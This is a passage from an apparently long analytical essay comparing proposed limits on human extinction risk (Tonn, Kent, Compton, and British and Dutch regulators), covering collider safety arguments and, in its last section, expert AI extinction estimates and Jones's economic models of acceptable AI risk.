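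Valuing unfinished projects can even be a reason to take more risk. Suppose humanity could either stop all research and hold its extinction risk at 10^-20 a year, or continue research at a risk of one in a million a year and complete physics in 1,000 years. Only the second policy could complete physics, and it has a 99.9% chance of doing so. Anyone who cares about finishing physics should choose it, although its yearly risk is 100 trillion times Tonn's limit. Knutzen allows for this kind of choice by suggesting that a shorter future in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential could be more meaningful than a longer one in which it doesn't.

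### Natural risks and the threshold

One objection to the limit is that the natural risk of extinction may exceed it. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds this risk using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk were a constant p a year, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − p)^200,000. For a p of 1 in 14,000, this chance is less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. For a p of 1 in 87,000, it is about 10%, so the risk is probably lower than that as well.

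One in 14,000 is about 7 × 10^15 times Tonn's limit, but it is only an upper bound on natural risk. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years shows that natural risk is not very high, but it is also consistent with a risk as low as 10^-20 a year.

However, other evidence makes this very likely. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago. If such impacts happen once in 66 million years, the yearly chance of one is about 1.5 × 10^-8. The risk from asteroids alone would then stay within Tonn's limit only if the chance that such an impact would kill everyone were below about one in 1.5 trillion. Nobody has grounds to be that confident that someone would survive. Surveys have found no asteroid of that size on course for Earth, which lowers the risk for the near future, but they can't rule out every large comet. Volcanoes and natural pandemics add to the total.

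Surprisingly, then, *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* states that humanity already meets the standard for human extinction, though "by chance, not by design". Perhaps Tonn thought that few if any threats could kill everyone on their own, and that extinction would take an unlikely sequence of events. Four independent disasters, each with a probability of one in 100,000, would together have a probability of 10^-20. But disasters often cause one another. A nuclear war could lead to famine, and famine to epidemics. If the first disaster still had a probability of one in 100,000 but each of the other three then had a one in ten chance of following, the probability of the whole sequence would be 10^-8, a trillion times the limit.

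A defender of the limit can reply that it should apply only to risks that people add. Regulators often make this distinction, as Britain does for radiation from power stations. No one imposes the risk of an asteroid impact on others, so a natural risk above 10^-20 would not excuse a company that created another risk above the limit.

This reply meets the objection, but it fits poorly with Tonn's reasons for having a limit. An asteroid would prevent future lives, interrupt projects and close off options just as thoroughly as a war would. Much of Tonn's case for human survival is that humans, unlike the dinosaurs, can foresee and prevent natural disasters.

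A limit on added risks alone could also make humanity less safe. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids would lower the yearly risk of extinction by 10^-10, but had a 10^-15 chance of causing extinction through misuse. The system would exceed the limit by a factor of 100,000, even though it would remove 100,000 times as much risk as it added. A sensible version of the limit would apply to the net change in risk, so that people could accept a small new risk in exchange for a larger reduction.

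### Showing that a probability is tiny

Even if a hazard's probability really were below 10^-20, nobody could show it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) explain why in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster gives the right answer only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The overall probability also has to include the possibility that it isn't:

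P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a careful analysis puts the chance that an experiment destroys humanity at 10^-20. Suppose also that the analysis has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of 10^-9, which is 100 billion times the limit, and the calculated 10^-20 adds almost nothing to the total. If the chance of disaster given a mistake stayed the same, meeting the limit would require analysts to make a serious mistake in no more than one of every 100 trillion analyses.

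As a simpler example, the chance that a fair coin lands heads 67 times in a row is below 10^-20. But if someone hands over a coin and says it is fair, the chance that it has two heads is far greater than 10^-20, and so is the chance of 67 heads in a row.

Mistakes can occur in the arithmetic, the model, or the scientific theory behind it. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo bomb test released about two and a half times the predicted energy. The bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing, an error that better arithmetic would not have corrected.

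Five independent arguments for safety, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, would all be wrong only once in 10^15 cases, which would be enough in the example of the experiment. In practice, arguments about the same hazard tend to rely on the same theories and data, so they can all be wrong together.

Estimates of the total risk of extinction are much less precise than this. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, found that none of the existing estimates came from a rigorous and suitable method. They compared several possible methods, from asking experts for a number to simulating large sets of possible worlds. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, the uncertainty is deep because extinction would take events that have been extremely rare or have never happened. According to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*,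 the danger also tends to come from hard-to-model interactions between social, environmental and economic systems, which makes any figure speculative.

The risk from a particular experiment may still be low even if the argument that it is low is flawed, and Tonn could say that the limit applies to the real probability of extinction, whether or not anyone can prove what it is. But if probabilities are degrees of belief based on evidence, as Adler thinks regulators should treat them, there may be no separate "real" probability. Either way, an official would need some way to decide whether an activity complied.

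Forbidding everything that nobody can prove safe would not solve the problem, because a ban can be dangerous too. An official deciding whether to ban research on new viruses can't show that either choice has less than a 10^-20 chance of causing extinction. The ban, for example, might leave the world without a vaccine when it needed one. The limit would rule out both choices, and the official would have to compare their risks in some other way.

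### Six levels of action

Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, set out six levels of action that societies could take if the risk of extinction is above the acceptable threshold. The levels call for increasing effort, from doing nothing (Level I) to an extreme war footing (Level VI), in which countries organise their economies around reducing the risk.

The appropriate level depends partly on the estimated risk over the next 1,000 years. Because the estimates are uncertain, Tonn and Stiefel use a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure. Analysts might say, for example, that the risk is between one in 10,000 and one in ten. The appropriate level also depends on which of three philosophical perspectives a society adopts: "no regrets", fairness or maintaining options. The last two correspond to criteria in the 2009 paper.

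Using a range is an improvement because it separates a risk that is clearly high from one that is merely unknown. But it doesn't work well with a threshold of 10^-20, because any honest upper estimate will exceed that figure and most lower estimates probably will too. Almost every case would therefore require action, and the threshold wouldn't help determine whether the right response was Level II or Level VI.

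The size of the risk and the cost of reducing it are better guides. At the American value of $14.2 million per death prevented, the lives of 8 billion people are worth about $114 quadrillion. Removing a yearly extinction risk of 10^-15, which is 100,000 times Tonn's limit, would then be worth about $114 a year. Counting 100 trillion future people equally would raise this to $1.4 million a year, which might pay for a small research group. At Tonn's limit, removing the risk to all 100 trillion would be worth $14.20 a year, the same as removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for one person.

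A war footing makes sense only for much larger risks. If it took a third of the world's output, it would cost roughly $40 trillion a year. If we count only people alive now and apply the American value to everyone, removing a yearly extinction risk of about one in 2,800 would justify that cost. The American value is too high for most countries, and a lower one would raise this threshold. Giving weight to future generations would lower it, possibly by a great deal.

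## The standards compared at local, regional and global scale

The easiest way to compare Tonn's limit with the regulators' limits is to hold one probability fixed and change the number of people exposed to it. Suppose everyone exposed to a hazard faces a one-in-a-million (10^-6) risk of death each year. The deaths may be independent, so that one person's death doesn't make anyone else's more likely, or they may have a common cause and happen all at once.

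| People exposed | Expected deaths per year | Chance that all die in a year, independent deaths | Chance that all die in a year, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neighbours | 0.001 | 10^-6,000 | 10^-6 |
| A region of 10 million | 10 | 10^-60,000,000 | 10^-6 |
| The world, 8 billion | 8,000 | 10^-48,000,000,000 | 10^-6 |

If everyone faced a 10^-6 risk of death each year and the deaths were independent, about 8,000 people would die worldwide every year, rarely many more or fewer, and there would be no real chance of extinction. If the same risk came from a single event that would kill everyone, nobody would die in almost every year, but the chance of extinction would be one in a million per year. Many hazards fall between these two cases. For example, a virus with a one in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a random tenth of humanity also gives each person a risk of 10^-6, but it would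 leave more than seven billion survivors.

An event that kills everyone kills each person, so a hazard can't be more likely to cause extinction than to kill any one person. A rule that nobody may face a yearly risk of death above one in a million, such as the Dutch limit for factories, therefore also caps the extinction risk from a hazard at one in a million a year. HSE also uses a figure of one in a million, but not as a cap. Its ceiling for the public is one in 10,000 a year, which would allow about a 1% chance of extinction per century.

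As more people are exposed, limits on large accidents become stricter than limits on individual risk. If an accident would kill everyone exposed, HSE's line for industrial sites (0.01 divided by the number of deaths) is stricter than its ceiling on individual risk once more than 100 people are exposed. In the Netherlands, the guide value for group risk is stricter than the individual limit once more than about 32 people are exposed.

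The size of a disaster also affects whether people can recover and learn from it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the people affected could recover. After a disaster wipes out a region, people elsewhere can help any survivors and change the rules. Bostrom points out that nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that ends humanity. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the regulators' numbers to extinction risk, since several of them came from risks that people had lived with for years.

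### Compton's three in a million

During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might start a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere or the oceans. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit on this extinction risk, saying that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) traces the limit to Compton's interview with the writer Pearl Buck, published in 1959.

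Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. The Los Alamos report gives convincing physical arguments against a runaway reaction, but no probability. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the number. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton considered three in a million about the highest acceptable risk for the wartime bomb effort.

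For each person, that is three times HSE's lower boundary, though it is the risk from one test and HSE's boundary is for a year. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born since. The danger turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still calls the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time.

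### How safe was the collider?

Kent writes mainly about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began colliding gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, in 2000. Some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract atomic nuclei, convert them into more strange matter, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

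Physicists thought this very unlikely. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, adapted from a report the laboratory had commissioned, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physics ruled it out. They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, and it has not turned into strange matter.

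Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used stars instead:

1. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays sometimes collide in space. Any slow strangelets they made would end up in the gas that forms new stars.
2. A strangelet would eventually destroy its star and release at least as much energy as a supernova.
3. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years. If a collision had more than a 10^-19 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, astronomers would see too many exploding stars.
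4. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so its yearly risk of making one is below 2 × 10^-9. Over the planned ten years, it is below 2 × 10^-8.

The results depend on which natural collisions count as similar enough to the collider's. The table gives the main bounds and the corresponding expected deaths among the six billion people alive at the time.

| Evidence | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
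|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energies | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Stars, main bound | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Stars, if the Earth were destroyed slowly | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, heavier nuclei at lower energies | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 10^-5 | 60,000 |

For heavier nuclei at RHIC's own energy, the Moon's survival sets no limit at all, because there have been too few such collisions.

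These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates. The true risk could be zero, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is right. He asks only whether the bounds would be reassuring enough without the theory. His test is whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound.

Some of the physicists' reassurances fail this test badly. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but if the yearly risk were as high as their bound allows, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". At that risk, the expected number of deaths is 600,000. After Kent objected, the reviewers removed the phrase, refined their calculations to get bounds ten times lower, and declined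 to say what risk was acceptable.

The bounds also rest on assumptions, and Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* describes several ways they could fail. For example, strangelets might last for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. One made in the collider could then survive long enough to start consuming the Earth, while one made in space would decay before it reached a star. These flaws don't affect the theoretical case for safety.

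### From 120 deaths to 10^-22 a year

Kent derives stricter limits in three steps:

1. **Expected deaths.** A 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. If society is at least as averse to a gamble with lives as to the same number of certain deaths, this risk is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. For the risk to be negligible, its probability would have to be well below 1.6 × 10^-10, the level at which one death is expected.
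2. **Existing policy.** For sites that store solid radioactive waste, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted efforts to reduce the risk to continue until it was below 10^-6 a year. The people most at risk typically number from a few to a few hundred, and Kent takes a typical accident to kill about five. That makes 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year. Dividing by six billion gives a limit of about 10^-15 a year for killing everyone.
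3. **Future lives.** If 10 billion people live for 100 years each, and humanity lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable, another billion years, then extinction would cost about 10^17 lives. That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to about 10^-22 a year.

The first step is convincing. A probability of 2 × 10^-8 sounds trivial because it is about an American's yearly risk of being killed by a shark, but extinction would kill everyone else as well. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replies that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, which is the expected number of deaths at the bound. At the American value of $14.2 million per death, a risk at the bound would cost $1.7 billion, even without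 any aversion to gambles.

The argument for 10^-15 is weaker. Like the reconstruction of Tonn's figure, it turns a limit on each person's risk into a limit on total expected deaths. The Board would have set the same figure for an accident likely to kill 500 people instead of five, but Kent's method would then have given a limit 100 times looser. In addition, 10^-6 was generally the point at which operators could stop looking for improvements. The Board's absolute ceiling was 10^-5, and starting from that gives about 10^-14.

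On future lives, Kent cites the Board's own principle that people living at any time deserve at least as much protection as people today. That principle may not cover people who would never be born, and Kent admits that it is hard to say who would be harmed by their absence. He suggests asking instead whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Anyone who answers no has little reason to accept the last step.

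Kent's stricter figure is a hundredth of the limit Tonn proposed six years later. Kent also mentions 10^-20, but only as an example of a threshold people are unlikely to agree on.

### Objections to such strict limits

One objection is that Kent considers the experiment's risk but not its benefits. He accepts this in part. The chance that physics leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives may well be larger than 10^-15, so a limit that low could be too strict. But the physicists had argued that the risk was negligible, and benefits can only show that a risk is worth taking. Kent also thinks most people would refuse to accept 120 certain deaths in exchange for RHIC's benefits.

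Another objection is that limits this strict would stop most human activity. Kent replies that regulators already use 10^-6 widely, and that careful work could push the bounds on particular catastrophes much lower. Brookhaven could have done more theoretical research and some cautious preliminary experiments before running the collider fully. He would reconsider the limits if they proved impossible to apply consistently, but he doesn't want to assume that they would.

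This reply underestimates the difficulty, because more research can lower a calculated bound but the calculation itself may be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from stars. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is over a million times the calculated yearly risk.

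Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, where the main fear was of a black hole. If the public would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument must be below 0.15%. They say that nobody had given a good reason to think it was that low. Under Kent's limit of 10^-15, treated as a limit for the whole experiment, that chance would have to be below one in 100 billion.

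The safety case for the LHC had several layers. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, which would make the cosmic-ray evidence apply to them. If they didn't keep a charge, the survival of dense stars would rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind this argument, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^-40. That is far below any proposed limit, but it leaves out the chance that the assessment is wrong.

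Errors of this kind did occur. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since nobody can live on a destroyed planet. They used the Earth's late formation to derive a new bound of 10^-12 a year on the risk from accelerators, which they called "reassuringly small". Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* found a mistake in this correction. If planets face a constant risk of destruction after they form, an old planet and a young one are equally likely to survive the next billion years, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about the risk.

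Kent also disputes that 10^-12 is reassuringly small. For six billion people it amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year, or about $85,000 at the American value of a life. Many laboratories could justify a loss of that size. If extinction would also prevent 10^17 future lives, the expected loss is 100,000 lives a year, which almost no experiment could justify. People who agree about the physics could therefore still disagree about whether to run the collider, depending on whether they count future lives.

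A third objection is that humanity already faces larger risks. Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent puts the chance of a collision with an asteroid ten kilometres across at 10^-8 a year, and the chance that one causes human extinction at between 10^-9 and 10^-8. The main bound for RHIC, 2 × 10^-9 a year, falls within this range, so whether the collider would pass the test depends on where in the range the asteroid risk lies.

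Kent rejects the asteroid test because one danger doesn't justify imposing another. An industry could not justify killing 10,000 bystanders a year by pointing out that everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years. People may also learn to deflect asteroids, which would make the natural risk avoidable. The same reasoning counts against limits set as a fraction of background mortality. Still, Kent acknowledges that many thoughtful people find the asteroid test reasonable, and the test does help show which dangers deserve attention first.

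### Agencies as judges of their own experiments

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, by the law professor Eric Johnson, argues that American agencies judge their own activities more leniently than other people's. EPA and FDA may act against a company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. The Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, let the RHIC particle collider start after one of the laboratory's models had put the risk of destroying the Earth at no more than one in 10,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the reviewers relied mainly on theory to rule out a disaster. However, EPA acts on cancer estimates that are often cautious upper bounds too.

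Johnson blames moral hazard, in which the person who decides gets the benefit while others bear much of the risk. Scientists would die with everyone else in a collider disaster, but they also gain discoveries and career advancement from the experiments. According to the judge Richard Posner, whom Johnson cites, every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted their results. The Department of Energy largely regulates its own safety, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess agencies on such questions.

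Johnson also cites Compton, who during the war approved building the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago without telling the university's president. Compton later explained that the president would have had to say no, and that "this answer would have been wrong".

NASA's Cassini probe posed a global hazard that did not threaten extinction. In 1999 it flew past the Earth on its way to Saturn, carrying 72 pounds of plutonium. NASA estimated the chance that it would burn up in the atmosphere at less than one in a million. If it had, the plutonium would have spread around the world and caused about 5,000 deaths from cancer. The expected number of deaths was therefore at most 0.005, and the risk to each person was about one in a trillion.

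If the flyby had been an industrial site's only hazard for a year, it would have met HSE's limit for accidents, which allows 5,000 deaths at a frequency of two in a million a year. Its risk would have been 25,000 times the Dutch guide value. Critics estimated that an accident would kill far more people, between 200,000 and 40 million. At a million deaths, the same probability would have exceeded HSE's limit too, by a factor of 100.

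NASA's probability estimate was also open to question. NASA put the chance that a software error would send Cassini off course at three in a trillion. Weeks after the flyby, it lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of the software used English units instead of metric ones.

These cases make Johnson's claim plausible, but he chose them because they were extreme, so we can't tell from them how often agencies favour their own projects. They are still a good reason to have someone outside the agency set the limit before the experiment is ready to run. Kent recommends the same thing, with experts who have no stake in the result joining the debate.

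### Extending the regulators' lines to everyone

Extending the regulators' lines for large accidents to 8 billion deaths gives other possible limits on extinction risk. HSE's line, with a slope of -1, gives 0.01 ÷ (8 × 10^9), or about 10^-12 a year. The Dutch line, with a slope of -2, gives 10^-3 ÷ (8 × 10^9)^2, or about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year. HSE's limit is 1,000 times the Dutch limit at 100 deaths and 80 billion times the Dutch limit at 8 billion deaths.

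Of the other lines, the US Army Corps' line for dams implies a limit on extinction risk of about 10^-13. Hong Kong's implies one in a billion (10^-9), and Australia's 2003 line for existing dams, which is flat beyond 100 deaths, implies one in 100,000 (10^-5). Overall, regulators' rules for dams and factories imply limits that differ by a factor of nearly 10^18.

HSE's line is based on a single point, at 50 deaths. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times as many. Extending the line that far with a slope of -1.2 instead of -1 would make the limit about 44 times stricter, and HSE has no evidence that could distinguish between the two slopes at that scale.

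The lines also apply to one site at a time. This works fairly well for factories, because two factories in different towns threaten different people. But every global hazard threatens the same 8 billion people. If 1,000 laboratories each posed an extinction risk of 10^-12 a year, the total would be about 10^-9 a year, and everyone would face all of it. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to cover all such activities together or be divided among them.

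Finally, the reasons for the lines don't apply to extinction. HSE based its line on a judgement about particular plants at Canvey Island. The Dutch line reflects concern about social disruption, which assumes that society survives. Neither line accounts for future generations. The calculation shows what a rule would imply if applied at every scale, but it isn't evidence of what British or Dutch regulators would accept.

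### The standards side by side

The table groups the main standards by whether they protect one person, limit large accidents or concern extinction. Each group lists the standards from loosest to strictest, though the units differ.

| Standard | Scope | Limit | Unit | Deaths covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, significant risk | Workplace | 10^-3 | Cancer, per working life | One worker |
| HSE ceiling, workers | Workplace | 10^-3 | Death, per year | One worker |
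| HSE ceiling, public | Local | 10^-4 | Death, per year | One person |
| EPA ceiling, air pollutants | Local | 10^-4 | Cancer, per lifetime | One person |
| Dutch floods | Regional | 10^-5 | Death, per year | One person |
| European railways | National | 10^-5 | Death, per year | One person |
| NRC goal, cancer | Within ten miles | 2 × 10^-6 | Death, per year | One average neighbour |
| HSE lower boundary | Local | 10^-6 | Death, per year | One person |
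| Dutch factories | Local | 10^-6 | Death, per year | One person |
| US space launches | Regional | 10^-6 | Death or serious injury, per launch | One person |
| FDA, animal drugs in meat | National | 10^-6 | Cancer, per lifetime | One person |
| NRC goal, prompt death | Within one mile | 5 × 10^-7 | Death, per year | One average neighbour |
| HSE, industrial sites | Local | 2 × 10^-4 | Accidents per year | 50 or more |
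| ONR, nuclear sites | Regional | 10^-5 | Accidents per year | 100 or more |
| Australia (2003), existing dams | Regional | 10^-5 | Failures per year | 100 or more |
| US Army Corps, existing dams | Regional | 10^-6 | Failures per year | 1,000 or more |
| Dutch guide value, factories | Local | 10^-9 | Accidents per year | 1,000 or more |
| Compton's reported limit | Global | 3 × 10^-6 | Extinction, apparently for the tests as a whole | Everyone alive |
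| Asteroid test | Global | 10^-9 | Extinction, per year | Everyone alive |
| HSE's line, extended | Global | 10^-12 | Extinction, per year | Everyone alive |
| Kent, present lives | Global | 10^-15 | Extinction, per year | Everyone alive |
| Tonn | Global | 10^-20 | Extinction, treated here as per year | Everyone alive and future generations |
| Kent, with future lives | Global | 10^-22 | Extinction, per year | Everyone alive and 10^17 future people |
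| Dutch line, extended | Global | 1.6 × 10^-23 | Extinction, per year | Everyone alive |

Differences in units explain little of the spread between the standards. Converting between annual and lifetime risk changes a limit about seventyfold, and converting between the risk of cancer and the risk of death usually changes it less. Tonn's limit, as reconstructed, is 10^14 times below HSE's lower boundary because of two assumptions. It caps total expected deaths at one millionth a year instead of capping each person's risk, which lowers the limit by a factor of 8 billion. It also counts the births of the next million years, which lowers the limit by a further factor of 12,500.

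The number of expected deaths a rule permits also matters. HSE's line allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from accidents of any one size, 10,000 times as many as the reconstruction. Applied to Kent's 10^17 future lives, HSE's allowance would give a limit of 10^-19, only ten times looser than Tonn's. Someone could therefore start from a fairly generous rule for factories and still reach a limit close to 10^-20 by assuming a long enough future.

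The Dutch line falls below 10^-20 without counting any future lives, because its formula squares the number of deaths. This does not support Tonn's limit. The Dutch formula gives extra weight to deaths that happen together, while the argument from future generations depends on how many people would otherwise be born, and someone could accept either and reject the other.

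## Regulators' numbers in the debate over AI risk

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the danger surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026).

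According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That risk is far above the limits regulators normally set.

### A 10% estimate beside the limits

Suppose the risk is exactly 10% and falls evenly over the ten years:

1. The chance of surviving the decade is 90%, so the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1%.
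2. Extinction would kill everyone together, so each person's yearly risk of death from AI is also about 1%.
3. That is 100 times HSE's ceiling for the public (10^-4), 10,000 times its broadly acceptable level (10^-6), and a billion billion times Tonn's limit (10^-20).

The average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying in a given year, and this added risk would more than double it. For a child aged 5 to 14, the added risk would be about 75 times the existing one.

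HSE's ceiling applies to the risk from one firm, while Hubinger's estimate covers the whole industry. If ten companies contributed equally, each would impose a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, which is still ten times the ceiling.

The comparison assumes that the estimate is meaningful, that the risk is imposed on people without their consent, and that the benefits of AI don't offset it. The second assumption is the easiest to defend. People who use a chatbot haven't agreed to a chance of extinction by doing so, and people who never use one face the same chance.

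### What the estimate is worth

Nobody has failure records for AI systems that escape human control, as engineers do for the parts of a chemical plant. Axios notes that people inside an AI lab may use a 10% figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Other well-known estimates are hard to compare with a limit. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most people survive. Axios also doesn't say what period either figure covers, and a 10% chance spread over a century is only about 0.1% a year.

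Surveys of experts have similar problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts thought that five of the risks were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if people adopted pragmatic safeguards over the next five years, according to the University of Queensland (2026). Neil Thompson of MIT, one of the researchers, said that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as intolerable. But the harms in the study included financial losses and authoritarian takeover, while nuclear and aviation limits mostly concern deaths and crashes.

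Experts also disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a large survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Its own survey found that the experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

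For these reasons, 10% is a poor measurement, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its accuracy. If Hubinger's figure is 100 times too high, the risk is about one in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's ceiling. Someone who thinks Hubinger has a 1% chance of being right, and that there is otherwise no risk, should arrive at the same number. To put the risk below one in a million a year, that person would have to be 99.99% sure that Hubinger is wrong. Few people could defend that much confidence about a technology with no track record, so the uncertainty is more of a problem for those who say AI would meet the regulators' limits than for those who doubt it.

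### Jones's case for accepting some risk

A drug that kills one patient in 100 may be worth taking if it cures a disease that would otherwise kill half of them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to AI, asking how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth and longer lives.

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", though 1% is also the yearly rate that Hubinger's estimate implies. The 10% growth rate is five times the United States average over the past 150 years.

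Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain in consumption from AI, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

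When they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value:

- With logarithmic utility, doubling someone's consumption does the same amount of good whether they are rich or poor. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three.
- If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that no amount of it can raise wellbeing above a fixed maximum, society should stop much sooner. In Jones's middle case it stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

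If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% of consumption and society should not start, however consumption is valued. The break-even risk is one-sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7% a year, which is roughly 15% over a decade. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" could therefore be above or below the break-even risk. If AI raised growth to only 5%, even the 1% risk would be too high.

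In Jones's second model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate from other causes, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
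| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone doesn't justify a 10% risk in the lower two rows, since even infinite wealth would raise those limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Longer lives do justify it, because the gain and the possible loss are then both years of life.

All of these figures are far above the regulators' limits. The smallest, 1.9%, is as much risk as a person would accumulate in about 190 years at HSE's ceiling. The figures are high partly because Jones assumes much larger benefits than any factory brings, but also because the model sets no ceiling on risk. It adds up everyone's gains and losses, the approach that Keating and the contractualists reject.

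Jones also points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and might accept risks that rich people would refuse. If so, no single level of risk would suit everyone, even though everyone would face the same one.

Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI brings wealth but no medical progress, the acceptable risk falls, as it does in Tonn's and Kent's arguments. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result assumes that people can't get longer lives any other way. If ordinary medicine would double life expectancy within a few centuries anyway, risking extinction would lengthen lives only during those centuries.

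The same method supports spending heavily on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's national income per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In the March 2025 draft, Jones adds that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

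### The death toll of delay

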